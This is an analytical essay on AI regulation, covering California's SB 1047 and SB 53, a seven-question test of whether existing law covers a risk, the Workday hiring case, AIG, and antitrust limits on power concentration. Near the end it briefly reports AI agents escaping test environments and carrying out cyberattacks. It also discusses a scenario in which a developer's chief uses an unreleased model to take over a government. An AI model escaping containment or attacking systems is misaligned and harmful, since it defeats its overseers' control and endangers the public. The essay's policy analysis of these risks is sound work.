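The right institution to handle a risk may still have done nothing about it. This matters for an argument about SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that preceded SB 53. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, including a way to shut a model down. Members of Congress complained that it largely ignored problems such as misinformation, discrimination and workforce displacement. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig replied that this was like rejecting a wildfire bill because it didn't address floods. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), he agreed that California and Congress should also deal with the other risks, and noted that California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI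 bills that year, many of them about those risks.

Lessig's analogy is a good answer to anyone who wants to vote down the wildfire bill. But if the state has no flood law, people on the flood plain are as exposed after the bill passes as they were before. The bill is still worth passing, but its supporters can't tell those people that another statute covers floods. Lessig's 50 bills likewise protected nobody until they passed.

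Supporters of a narrow safety law also have to make sure that it doesn't block later laws on the risks it leaves out. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which announced the company's two frameworks, would leave states free to regulate whatever a federal safety law did not cover, such as child safety and consumer protection. The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated is less careful about the powers of federal agencies.

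### Whether a common cause needs a common law

Lessig's analogy fits AI less well here because fires and floods have different causes. Amodei traces safety risks, job losses, threats to liberty and shifts in military power to the same cause, the rapid growth of AI capabilities. *When Power Writes the Rules*, an online reply to Amodei, uses that argument against his division of labor. Its author, Deep Bitcheese Brew, is a self-described "human-AI hybrid" with no evident expertise, so the argument has to be judged on its merits.

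The argument is that growing capabilities create risks, and risks create a demand for regulation. Regulation then gives authority to the companies and agencies closest to the technology, which use that authority to acquire more AI. If so, a policy that handles safety and power separately will miss how regulating for safety gives those companies and agencies more power. The reply is unfair in claiming that Amodei hardly discusses power, since he devotes a section to the state and mentions companies, such as the East India Company, that took on some state functions. It is right that he wants transparency about how companies develop models but offers the public no way to learn how armies, intelligence services and government offices use them.

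Risks that share a cause don't always need to share a law. Cars cause crashes, smog and congestion, and governments deal with these through separate vehicle standards, emission limits and road planning. Treating risks together makes more sense when a measure can act on their shared cause. Amadori, who works at the advocacy group ControlAI, wants global restrictions on developing powerful AI, not only on deploying it. Such restrictions could slow all three excluded risks.

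Covering two risks in one law also makes sense when the remedy for one makes the other worse. For example, if only three companies can afford to pass the tests for biological weapons, the tests might make an attack less likely but leave the country more dependent on those three. Two committees drafting two bills could easily overlook this, so a legislator who keeps the laws separate should have someone check each against the other.

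### Whether wider bills fail

Even a legislator who rejects the first three claims might leave a risk out to save the bill. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, defended New York's RAISE bill on similar grounds while it awaited the governor's signature. The bill's critics agreed that AI could cause disasters but objected to the bill's vague terms and the state's limited capacity to enforce it. Salib replied that such objections would apply to almost any law, and that if a reasonable bill fails, the likely result is a worse one or none. The objection that a bill leaves risks out is weak for the same reason, since every bill leaves something out.

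Salib's argument for voting for an existing bill doesn't show that a bill with a longer list of risks would have failed. The best evidence on that comes from *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It compared six state bills with European and voluntary rules and found that the heaviest approaches failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required the ability to shut models down and put duties on data center operators and auditors as well as developers. An early version of RAISE would have stopped developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed that rule. Legislators also removed compulsory outside audits from SB 53 and RAISE, though Illinois kept them.

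These provisions all concern how much a company must do about a risk, not how many risks the law covers. The list of risks grew when SB 53 added loss of control to weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and New York and Illinois followed. SB 1047 was already fairly narrow, and members of Congress criticized it for that.

The sample is only six bills. Three became law, one was vetoed, and two, in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still pending when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. None covered job loss or gradual disempowerment, so nobody knows how a bill that did would fare in a US state. The European Union enacted wider coverage, though with weaker duties for the additional risks. The exclusions that SB 53's opponents won suggest that wider scope can also lose votes.

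Long lists have drawbacks even after a bill passes. Amodei reports that when Anthropic committed to a fixed list of safety requirements, items that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks weren't on the list. He uses this to warn against writing detailed rules too early, but it is equally a reason not to treat a short list as complete.

The claim about failing bills therefore gives a reason to keep heavy duties on any of the three risks out of a safety bill that could otherwise pass, but little reason to keep out light ones. Moving labor displacement to a separate bill does the least harm, because labor committees and statistics agencies can take it up. Moving power concentration does more harm, because the evaluators and reports that a safety law creates are a good way to detect it. There may be no separate bill that could take up gradual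 disempowerment.

Opponents also argue that wide duties favor the companies that already lead the market, because compliance is a heavier burden for small firms. Salib accepts that this is true of any regulation. But the objection applies mostly to duties that cover many companies, not to duties that cover many risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high threshold to reduce the pressure toward market concentration, and a law that covered ten risks but applied only above their $1 billion threshold would leave startups alone. Anthropic's framework has similar thresholds: more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, plus either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

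A threshold doesn't stop the companies above it from shaping the rules. As *When Power Writes the Rules* points out, the people who know most about testing frontier models work for the companies that build them, so regulators would have to learn from the firms they regulate. Amodei's company would be one of those firms. Some entrenchment of the leading companies may be acceptable when the risk is biological weapons, but it is part of the harm when the risk is power concentration. A legislator who adds power concentration to a developer duty should therefore ask whether the duty would leave the same few companies stronger.

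## How to test whether another law covers a risk

The argument that other institutions should handle an excluded risk works only if they are able to. Existing law nearly always applies to AI, as defenders of the argument often point out. Fraud is still fraud if a chatbot writes the letter, and a merger of two AI companies is still a merger. But the fact that a law applies does little to show that it can handle the risk. In the Apex story, competition law applied to the company throughout.

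A law *applies* to a risk if it governs some of the people or conduct involved. It *deals with* the risk if it would in practice prevent, stop or remedy the harm. For example, a speed limit applies to a bank robber's getaway car but does not deal with the robbery.

### The seven questions

The coverage test needs a concrete risk, with someone doing something and someone suffering for it. "Power concentration" is too vague to test. A chief executive who uses an unreleased model to take control of the government is specific enough. For each instrument that might deal with the risk, an analyst asks:

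1. **Conduct.** Does the law forbid or regulate the conduct that causes the harm? A duty to give notice of layoffs regulates how a bank announces job cuts, but not whether it makes them.
2. **Actor.** Does it bind the actor whose choice matters? An order against one insurer changes little if its competitors set the pace.
3. **Authority.** Does some authority have jurisdiction and the information it needs? It may need the power to demand records as well as staff who can understand them. The information can come through a different law, as when tax records expose a cartel.
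4. **Case.** Can someone bring a case? That person must know about the harm, have a legal right to sue and be able to pay for it. If only an agency can sue, the question is whether it is likely to.
5. **Timing.** Can the law act before the harm is irreversible? Fear of later punishment can prevent harm too, but it won't deter someone who expects to control the courts by then.
6. **Remedy.** Does the remedy stop or undo the harm? Damages can replace lost wages, but they can't rerun an election.
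7. **Independence.** Does the enforcer stay independent of the power it checks? An agency can lose its independence without any corruption, for example by relying on a company's software or advice.

The answers can affect one another. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) links to a report that the Justice Department has asked a federal judge to stop a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over gas turbines run by the AI company xAI. The department reportedly cites national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's model. Bot Mutiny is a small news site, so anyone relying on the report should check the court filings. If the report is accurate, a private group's right to sue a company may depend on a government that is also the company's customer.

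### Three results

A single "no" can mean that the law doesn't cover the risk, because every step the questions describe has to happen. For example, a strict rule does nothing if nobody can find out who broke it. Small doubts also add up. If an analyst is 90% sure that each answer is "yes" and the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven are "yes" is only about 48%.

Some failures matter less than others. Slow courts are tolerable if money can make up for the harm, and a weak remedy may be enough if the threat of it deters most people. Whoever runs the test should explain why a particular "no" doesn't matter rather than dismiss it because the other six answers are good.

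The test has three possible results:

- **Covered.** Every answer is "yes" for the whole risk, or the analyst can show that a "no" is harmless.
- **Partly covered.** The law passes for an identifiable part of the risk, such as certain victims, companies or places. The analyst has to say which part, because the rest is a coverage gap unless another instrument deals with it.
- **Covered in name only.** The law applies to some of the people or conduct involved, but no part of the risk passes.

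A law that covers a risk in name only can do more damage than an obvious gap, because officials who believe someone else is responsible for the risk have no reason to look into it further.

### Hiring software and *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to process applications, and been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

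These decades-old laws bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the main claims proceed because the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had given it part of an employer's traditional work, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job.

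At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. Workday's lawyer conceded that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless the employers knew. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable. She thought Congress had already closed this gap with the word "agent", so the courts did not need to wait for a new statute.

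Under the ruling, a company that sells spreadsheets is not an employer's agent when the employer uses one to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. The same reasoning might protect a developer whose general-purpose model is built into another company's hiring product. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. That left claims of *disparate impact*, which means a practice harms a protected group much more than others, regardless of intent.

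Even this theory does not protect every applicant in the country. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination (HR Dive, 2026), but two federal appeals courts, whose regions include Illinois and Florida, have held that they can't. In June 2026, Lin also let applicants from outside California sue under California law, because they allege that Workday took part in the discrimination from its headquarters there (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*).

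Getting the necessary information is harder. The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let people aged 40 and over join the age claim if Workday's AI had assessed them and not recommended them. They did not have to show that they would otherwise have got the job, because having to compete on unequal terms was enough of an injury to seek an order stopping the practice. Workday hosts the applicants' data, and its contracts restrict its access except under a court order. Lin expected that graduation years could often be used to estimate ages.

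More than 15,000 people joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse a wider class action covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday argues that nothing shows its AI ever assessed most of the 15,000. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages, and that applicants described the same rejections and silence at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge has not ruled on any of this, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027.

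If she agrees with Workday, the people who joined could still sue one by one, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). But a single applicant would struggle to gather the statistics needed to prove disparate impact. A Reuters report, published in French by Boursorama as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, cites experts who think such lawsuits are rare partly because applicants don't know that an employer is using AI.

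The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could make up for this, but it has withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. It had supported Mobley with a brief, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory. That September, an internal memo told EEOC staff to close nearly all pending complaints based on that theory and to send the workers letters allowing them to sue within 90 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The statutes have not changed, but only people who can find a lawyer can now use this part of them.

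US law partly covers discrimination by hiring software. It is strongest on conduct and actor, because the courts have found an old rule that applies and a defendant it can bind. The remedy is also strong, because an order to change Workday's tools could help applicants at many employers at once. The law is weakest on information and on who can bring a case, and after more than three years no court has decided whether the software discriminates. How much of this discrimination the law covers depends on the ruling that follows the March hearing.

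The case partly supports the defenders of short lists, since a court applied existing law to a new technology. But judges had decades of discrimination cases to draw on, including a 1982 decision against a pension administrator whose formula paid men more than women. If software rejects an applicant for no unlawful reason, in a labor market with fewer jobs for everyone, the applicant has no discrimination claim.

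### AIG and the space between supervisors

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold *credit default swaps*, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if someone else's debt goes bad. By 2007 its swaps covered more than $500 billion of debt, including roughly $80 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages. An insurer selling ordinary policies has to hold reserves, but AIG had set aside almost nothing for the swaps. When the mortgage securities lost value, buyers demanded cash as collateral, and AIG ran out of cash. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Taxpayers carried the risk until AIG repaid the money, which left the government with a profit of around $23 billion.

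AIG had several supervisors. State insurance departments supervised its insurance companies but not its Financial Products unit. A 2000 federal law kept most swaps outside the oversight of the agencies that regulate securities and futures. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that mainly oversaw savings banks, was responsible for the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank. AIG used that agency's oversight to satisfy European rules that required a supervisor for the entire group.

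Before 2008, then, an official could have correctly identified AIG's supervisor as the Office of Thrift Supervision. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the agency lacked the capability to supervise a company of that size and complexity, and had not understood that its responsibility extended to Financial Products. In 2009 the agency's acting head told Congress that, in hindsight, it should have made AIG stop selling these swaps before December 2005, when AIG stopped on its own.

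The agency had jurisdiction over the right company, so AIG passes the actor test. It fails the information test because the agency did not recognize the danger, and the timing test because by 2006 an order to stop selling swaps would have left the existing contracts in force. The agency's independence was also doubtful, since it depended on fees from the firms it supervised and some of them could switch to another regulator. So the agency supervised AIG's swaps without effectively covering the risk. The gap between supervisors does not explain all of AIG's losses, because its insurance companies, which the states did supervise, also lost billions by lending out securities and putting the cash they received into mortgage investments.

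Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary leads the council, in which the heads of the main financial regulators look for dangers to the whole system, including those that no single regulator would see. By a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's, the council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. This directly addresses AIG's problem, because the council can assign a supervisor based on the danger a company poses instead of the kind of license it holds.

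The council used this power on four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a federal judge to overturn its designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three by October 2018. A release can be right. GE Capital, for example, had sold much of its business by then. But the council's record shows that an analyst has to apply the test again after a reform, because a power that depends on the Treasury secretary's vote can go unused for years.

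### Who has to prove it

Whoever claims that another law covers a risk should have to show it. If the claim is true, they can do this easily by naming the statute, the enforcer and the person who could bring a case. To prove the opposite, a critic would have to search every body of law and show that none of them works. For discrimination by hiring software, for example, a defender of existing law could name the statutes, the court and the plaintiffs, but would then have to admit the problems with data and enforcement.

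The best objection to this rule is that it encourages critics to invent dangers. If a critic only has to name a risk, legislators could spend all their time explaining why existing law is good enough. People who want a new legal duty also normally have to justify it. The critic should therefore first describe a plausible way for the harm to happen, in enough detail for someone to apply the seven questions. The burden of proof then moves to whoever says another law covers the risk. If they can't meet it, the critic has established a coverage gap but must still show that a developer duty would close it.

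The proof required that another law covers a risk should depend on whether the harm can be undone. For hiring discrimination, a reasonable expectation that courts will adapt may be enough, because they can order changes and award damages later. For a seizure of power, anyone who claims that another law covers the risk should have to show that its enforcer could find out about the seizure in time and would still be free to act. Past use of a power is the best evidence, so an authority that has already used it against a similar company or official deserves more trust than one that has it only on paper, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did with AIG.

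## Whether competition law covers concentrated power

People who say that another law covers power concentration usually mean competition law, which has long been used against powerful companies. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil, and a Justice Department case filed against AT&T in 1974 led to the end of its telephone monopoly ten years later. Those companies had power over a market. If someone gains power over a government, competition law helps only when the way they gained it also harmed competition and enforcers can prove that.

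### What US enforcers have to prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolizing a market. A case usually goes through four steps:

1. The enforcer defines a market by asking what buyers would switch to if the price rose slightly.
2. It shows that the company has monopoly power, meaning that it can control prices or keep competitors out. Judges usually infer this from a large and lasting share, often two-thirds or more, in a market that newcomers find hard to enter.
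3. It shows exclusionary conduct, meaning that the company won or kept its power by shutting out rivals. An example is a contract that stops phone makers from offering a competing product.
4. The company can reply that the conduct had a legitimate benefit for customers, and the judge weighs the benefit against the harm.

Size alone is lawful because a company can grow large by serving customers well, which competition is supposed to encourage. Google relies on this principle in its appeal against a ruling that it monopolized search. According to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google argues, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." A company that gained its monopoly fairly may even charge whatever buyers will pay.

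A developer could automate its own research, pull a year ahead of everyone else and end up selling 90% of the country's AI services without buying any rivals or signing any exclusive contracts. It would have monopoly power but would have broken no rule, so nobody would have a case under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" allows enforcers to act on a forecast. Companies must also notify the antitrust agencies of large deals and wait before closing them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, tried to buy Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

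### The European rules

EU law forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. Dominance itself is lawful, as in the United States, but the EU's threshold for it is lower. European judges generally presume dominance at a market share of 50% or more, and abuse can include charging unfair prices. EU cases are no faster than American ones. The European Commission began investigating how Google favored its own shopping service in 2010, fined it in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024.

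The Digital Markets Act avoids much of this delay. It sets fixed rules for "gatekeepers", companies that run large "core platform services" such as search engines, app stores, messaging, operating systems and cloud computing. The usual thresholds are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, plus either annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a particular practice harmed competition. In April 2025, 13 months after the rules began to bind gatekeepers, it fined Meta €200 million. According to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*, Meta had offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between letting it combine their data for personalized advertising and paying for a subscription.

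The EU's Digital Markets Act did not originally list AI models among the services it covers. Google's AI answers fall under the act as part of its search engine, but a developer that sells a stand-alone model to businesses could fall outside it. The act's rules also concern access, choice and data, so a gatekeeper could follow all of them and still supply the only AI advisers that a government trusts.

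### Five equal developers

To judge how concentrated a market is, US agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. A single seller with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000. Five developers with 20% each score:

5 × 20² = 5 × 400 = 2,000

The US antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the Trump administration kept in 2025, treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market split equally among five developers would score 2,000, but the guidelines apply only to mergers, so this score alone has no legal consequence.

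If two of the five merge, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20, and the index rises by 800 points to 1,600 + 1,200 = 2,800. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, so they would presume this one is. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, and the guidelines don't bind judges. The agencies also presume that a merger is illegal if the merged company has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100 points. The Apex merger, which would have put 60% of the computing power behind US AI in one company, would almost certainly have met that test if computing power was the right measure of the market.

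Other changes trigger neither presumption:

- One developer grows from 20% to 60% by building better models, and the other four shrink to 10% each. The index doubles to 4,000, but nobody has merged.
- A developer with 20% buys a startup with 1%. The index rises by 2 × 20 × 1 = 40 points, even if the startup would have become its strongest rival.
- A chipmaker buys a company that distributes AI models. The two don't compete, so the index doesn't move at all.

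Other sections of the guidelines cover purchases of likely future rivals and of companies that rivals depend on, but under those sections the agencies have to build the case from evidence, without a presumption.

The index can also miss power because it measures one market at a time. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. If our five developers all rented from one cloud company, the index would be 2,000 for models and 10,000 for the cloud service they run on.

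### How long cases take

The US government brought its two best-known recent monopoly cases against technology companies within two months of each other.

| | United States v. Google (search) | FTC v. Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | October 2020 | December 2020 |
| Ruling on liability | August 2024: Google illegally maintained a monopoly | November 2025: Meta has no monopoly |
| Remedy | Decision in September 2025, final judgment in December 2025 | None |
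| Appeal | Argument set for January 2027 | Argument set for January 2027 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the Justice Department sued Google, and before the trial began. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in his remedy decision that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but banned exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine. The other main remedies, according to *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026), require Google to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors and to license its search results and text advertisements to them.

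Google can still pay to be the default search engine, and Sharma notes that Mehta expected no other company to outbid it. Soon after the judgment, Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini models into Siri. So Google, having just lost a monopoly case, used its position in one market to strengthen itself in the next, apparently within the rules. Sharma still thinks the data sharing and licensing could help rivals if the terms are good enough.

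The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but by May a technical committee had not settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for a qualified competitor, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). On October 30 the judge said he was concerned about the delay, according to Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026).

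AI companies may not get the data at all. Google argues that their products did not exist in the period that the case covers and that they are succeeding without its help. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that the committee told the judge in November that Google could supply search results to these companies but block them from using the results for "grounding", which means basing a model's answers on retrieved text. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, reports that the court will hear both this appeal and the Meta case in January.

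The Meta case shows how delay can decide the outcome. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and no regulator opposed either deal at the time. The FTC argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not at the time of the trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replies that it has no monopoly now because it competes with TikTok and YouTube (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). If Meta is right, a company can hold a monopoly for years and escape an order as long as rivals arrive before the trial. That may be tolerable when the only harm was a worse social network for a few years, which the rivals have already ended, but not when the company has used those years to make a government dependent on it.

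The same question of timing makes AI models a poor target for a monopoly case today. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each held first place since 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' blind comparisons of answers. These changes in the lead are evidence against lasting monopoly power, at least over models. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun agrees that models are increasingly interchangeable, but he expects personal AI agents to be different. An agent that knows a user's preferences and acts through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Google, Meta and Microsoft are already bundling agents with their everyday products. Von Thun wants regulators to act now, while the market for agents is still competitive. Section 2 gives them little basis to act that early, because even a claim of attempted monopolization requires proof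 that the attempt is dangerously likely to succeed.

### Partnerships, cross-shareholdings and Nvidia

The largest technology companies have mostly gained influence over AI developers without buying them. Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did the same with Anthropic, often in deals that also made the investor a supplier of cloud computing. Competition authorities reviewed these partnerships but did not undo them. The European Commission decided in 2024 that its merger rules did not apply to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. In 2024 and 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also found that its merger rules did not cover Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic or Microsoft's in OpenAI, though the OpenAI decision took more than a year. The FTC demanded documents about the three partnerships in January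 2024. A year later its staff warned in a report of restricted access to computing power and high costs of switching cloud providers, but no lawsuit followed.

US merger law covers the purchase of a minority stake, unless the buyer holds it purely as an investment and doesn't use it to reduce competition. In its search case against Google, the Justice Department first asked the judge to make the company sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped the request in March 2025.

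Since then the ties have multiplied. In a Los Angeles Times opinion article, the law professor Nikolas Guggenberger writes that Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed $105 billion for its data centers, and that it plans to invest $10 billion in Anthropic. He wants enforcers to investigate these investments, shared directors, and deals in which a company hires a startup's staff instead of buying the startup. The index and its thresholds work best for mergers of two rivals, and none of these arrangements looks much like one. Nvidia and OpenAI sell different things, and the Clayton Act's ban on sitting on the boards of two competitors does not apply to a supplier and its customer.

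The Justice Department is examining Nvidia's agreement to buy all of Hugging Face, the main platform on which developers share open AI models, for $12.93 billion. Officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies. The inquiry is part of a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, officials in that investigation have also examined Nvidia's 2025 deal to license technology from the chip startup Groq and hire its engineers. They have also asked whether Nvidia gave larger allocations of scarce AI chips to customers who bought its other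 products. The department may never sue, but it can still act before the Hugging Face purchase closes, which Nvidia expects in the first half of 2027. By contrast, the FTC sued over Instagram eight years after Meta had bought it.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI companies concerns risks to consumers, not concentration. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguishes it from the earlier study of partnerships. The agency confirmed the inquiry on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, after reports of AI agents that escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. When it confirmed the inquiry, the FTC did not say whether it had found any violation. The inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and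 METR*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) expected formal demands for information within weeks.

A financial crash could test merger law more than the boom has. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those the railroads went through, unless regulators act first. US law makes this easier by letting companies defend an otherwise illegal merger if they show that the target is about to fail, can't reorganize in bankruptcy and has no other buyer that would harm competition less. If several developers collapsed at once, only the largest companies might have the cash to buy them.

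### Whether antitrust is supposed to protect democracy

Enforcers are limited by what they must prove, but a deeper dispute is over what competition law is for. Under the *consumer welfare standard*, judges ask mainly whether conduct harms buyers through price, output, quality or innovation. Robert Bork, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in 1978 that Congress had intended this from the start, and the Supreme Court borrowed his phrase the following year. On this view, a merger that lowers prices is good even if it makes the company's owners politically powerful, and other laws, such as rules on lobbying and campaign money, should deal with their influence.

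History also supports the opponents. Senator John Sherman told Congress in 1890 that a country that would not accept a king in politics should not accept one over the necessities of life. When Congress tightened merger law in 1950, several legislators had the German cartels in mind. In his 2020 article "Fascism and Monopoly", law professor Daniel Crane concluded that concentrated industry, above all the chemical giant IG Farben, had made it easier for Hitler to consolidate power.

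Guggenberger gives a present-day example of how concentrated power can do harm without anyone's evil intentions. Markets spread decisions among many people, so that one person's mistake doesn't bring down the system. Nvidia lost more than $1.3 trillion in market value after reports about the private life of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the resulting security concerns. Guggenberger thinks that no economy should be so exposed to one man's conduct, but a judge who considered only chip prices would not object to that exposure.

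Critics of a political standard for competition law argue that it would lead to more mistakes and more abuse. Judges can compare prices before and after a merger, but they have no accepted way to measure a company's influence over a senator. Frank Easterbrook, a scholar who later became a judge, argued in 1984 that wrongly forbidding a useful practice does more harm than wrongly allowing a monopoly, because the ban remains while the monopoly's high prices attract competitors who weaken it. Market concentration is also an unreliable sign of political power. American car dealers are mostly local businesses, yet they have persuaded many states to stop manufacturers from selling cars directly to the public.

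Easterbrook's argument works less well for AI because it assumes that monopolies correct themselves. Competitors might never arrive if a lead in AI research produces a bigger lead, or if the leading company influences the rules that would let them in. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes a milder loop that already operates, in which computing power makes better models, which attract customers, whose money buys more computing power. It is unclear whether this loop is strong enough to keep rivals out for good, but the frequent changes of leader suggest that so far it isn't.

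The worry that presidents will abuse antitrust law is harder to answer. In 1971 President Nixon discussed threatening the television networks with an antitrust suit to get friendlier coverage. The same year he ordered the Justice Department not to appeal a case against the conglomerate ITT, which later settled. A president can therefore misuse antitrust law by enforcing it or by holding back. A broader standard would make it easier to find a pretext for suing a critic, though keeping the standard narrow would not stop a president from going easy on a friend.

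Nvidia is a current example of why people worry. President Trump has disclosed that he owns Nvidia stock, and his Justice Department is investigating the company. On November 22, 2026, he publicly called for Jensen Huang to return after resigning, and the next day the board reinstated Huang with what Nvidia described as input from senior government officials, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Reuters found no sign that Trump had any part in the antitrust investigation, and the administration disputes claims of political interference at the department. Even so, under either standard, Nvidia's directors would have had to decide whether to please a president whose officials were reviewing the company's largest pending deal.

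Legislators who want antitrust to protect democracy could reduce the scope for abuse by setting numerical limits instead of a broad political test. For example, they could bar any company with more than 30% of the AI chip market from buying an AI developer or a platform that distributes models. Such a rule would sometimes block a harmless deal, but it would leave officials less room to reward or punish companies for political reasons.

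Changing the purpose of competition law would also do less than either side suggests. It could decide close merger cases and make judges more willing to break up a company that has already lost its case. But it would not by itself make it an antitrust offense for a chief executive whose company holds 20% of its market to take over a government.

### Applying the coverage test

How well competition law covers concentrated power differs considerably between two scenarios. In the first, a dominant chipmaker or developer shuts out its rivals with exclusive contracts or by buying them. In the second, the takeover scenario, the head of a frontier developer uses an unreleased model to gain control of the government.

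| Question | Shutting out rivals | Taking over the government |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Yes | No, unless the plan also involves harm to competition |
| Actor | Yes | Partly: the company and its head, but not the federal government |
| Authority | Yes, though officials may need years | No: agencies have no antitrust reason to inspect how he uses the model |
| Case | Yes: agencies, states, and injured rivals or customers | No: losing political influence is not an antitrust injury |
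| Timing | Good for mergers, poor for monopolies | No |
| Remedy | Mixed: judges can block a deal but rarely break up a company | No: selling a subsidiary won't restore a government |
| Independence | Doubtful if the president favors or dislikes the company | No, once he controls the enforcers |

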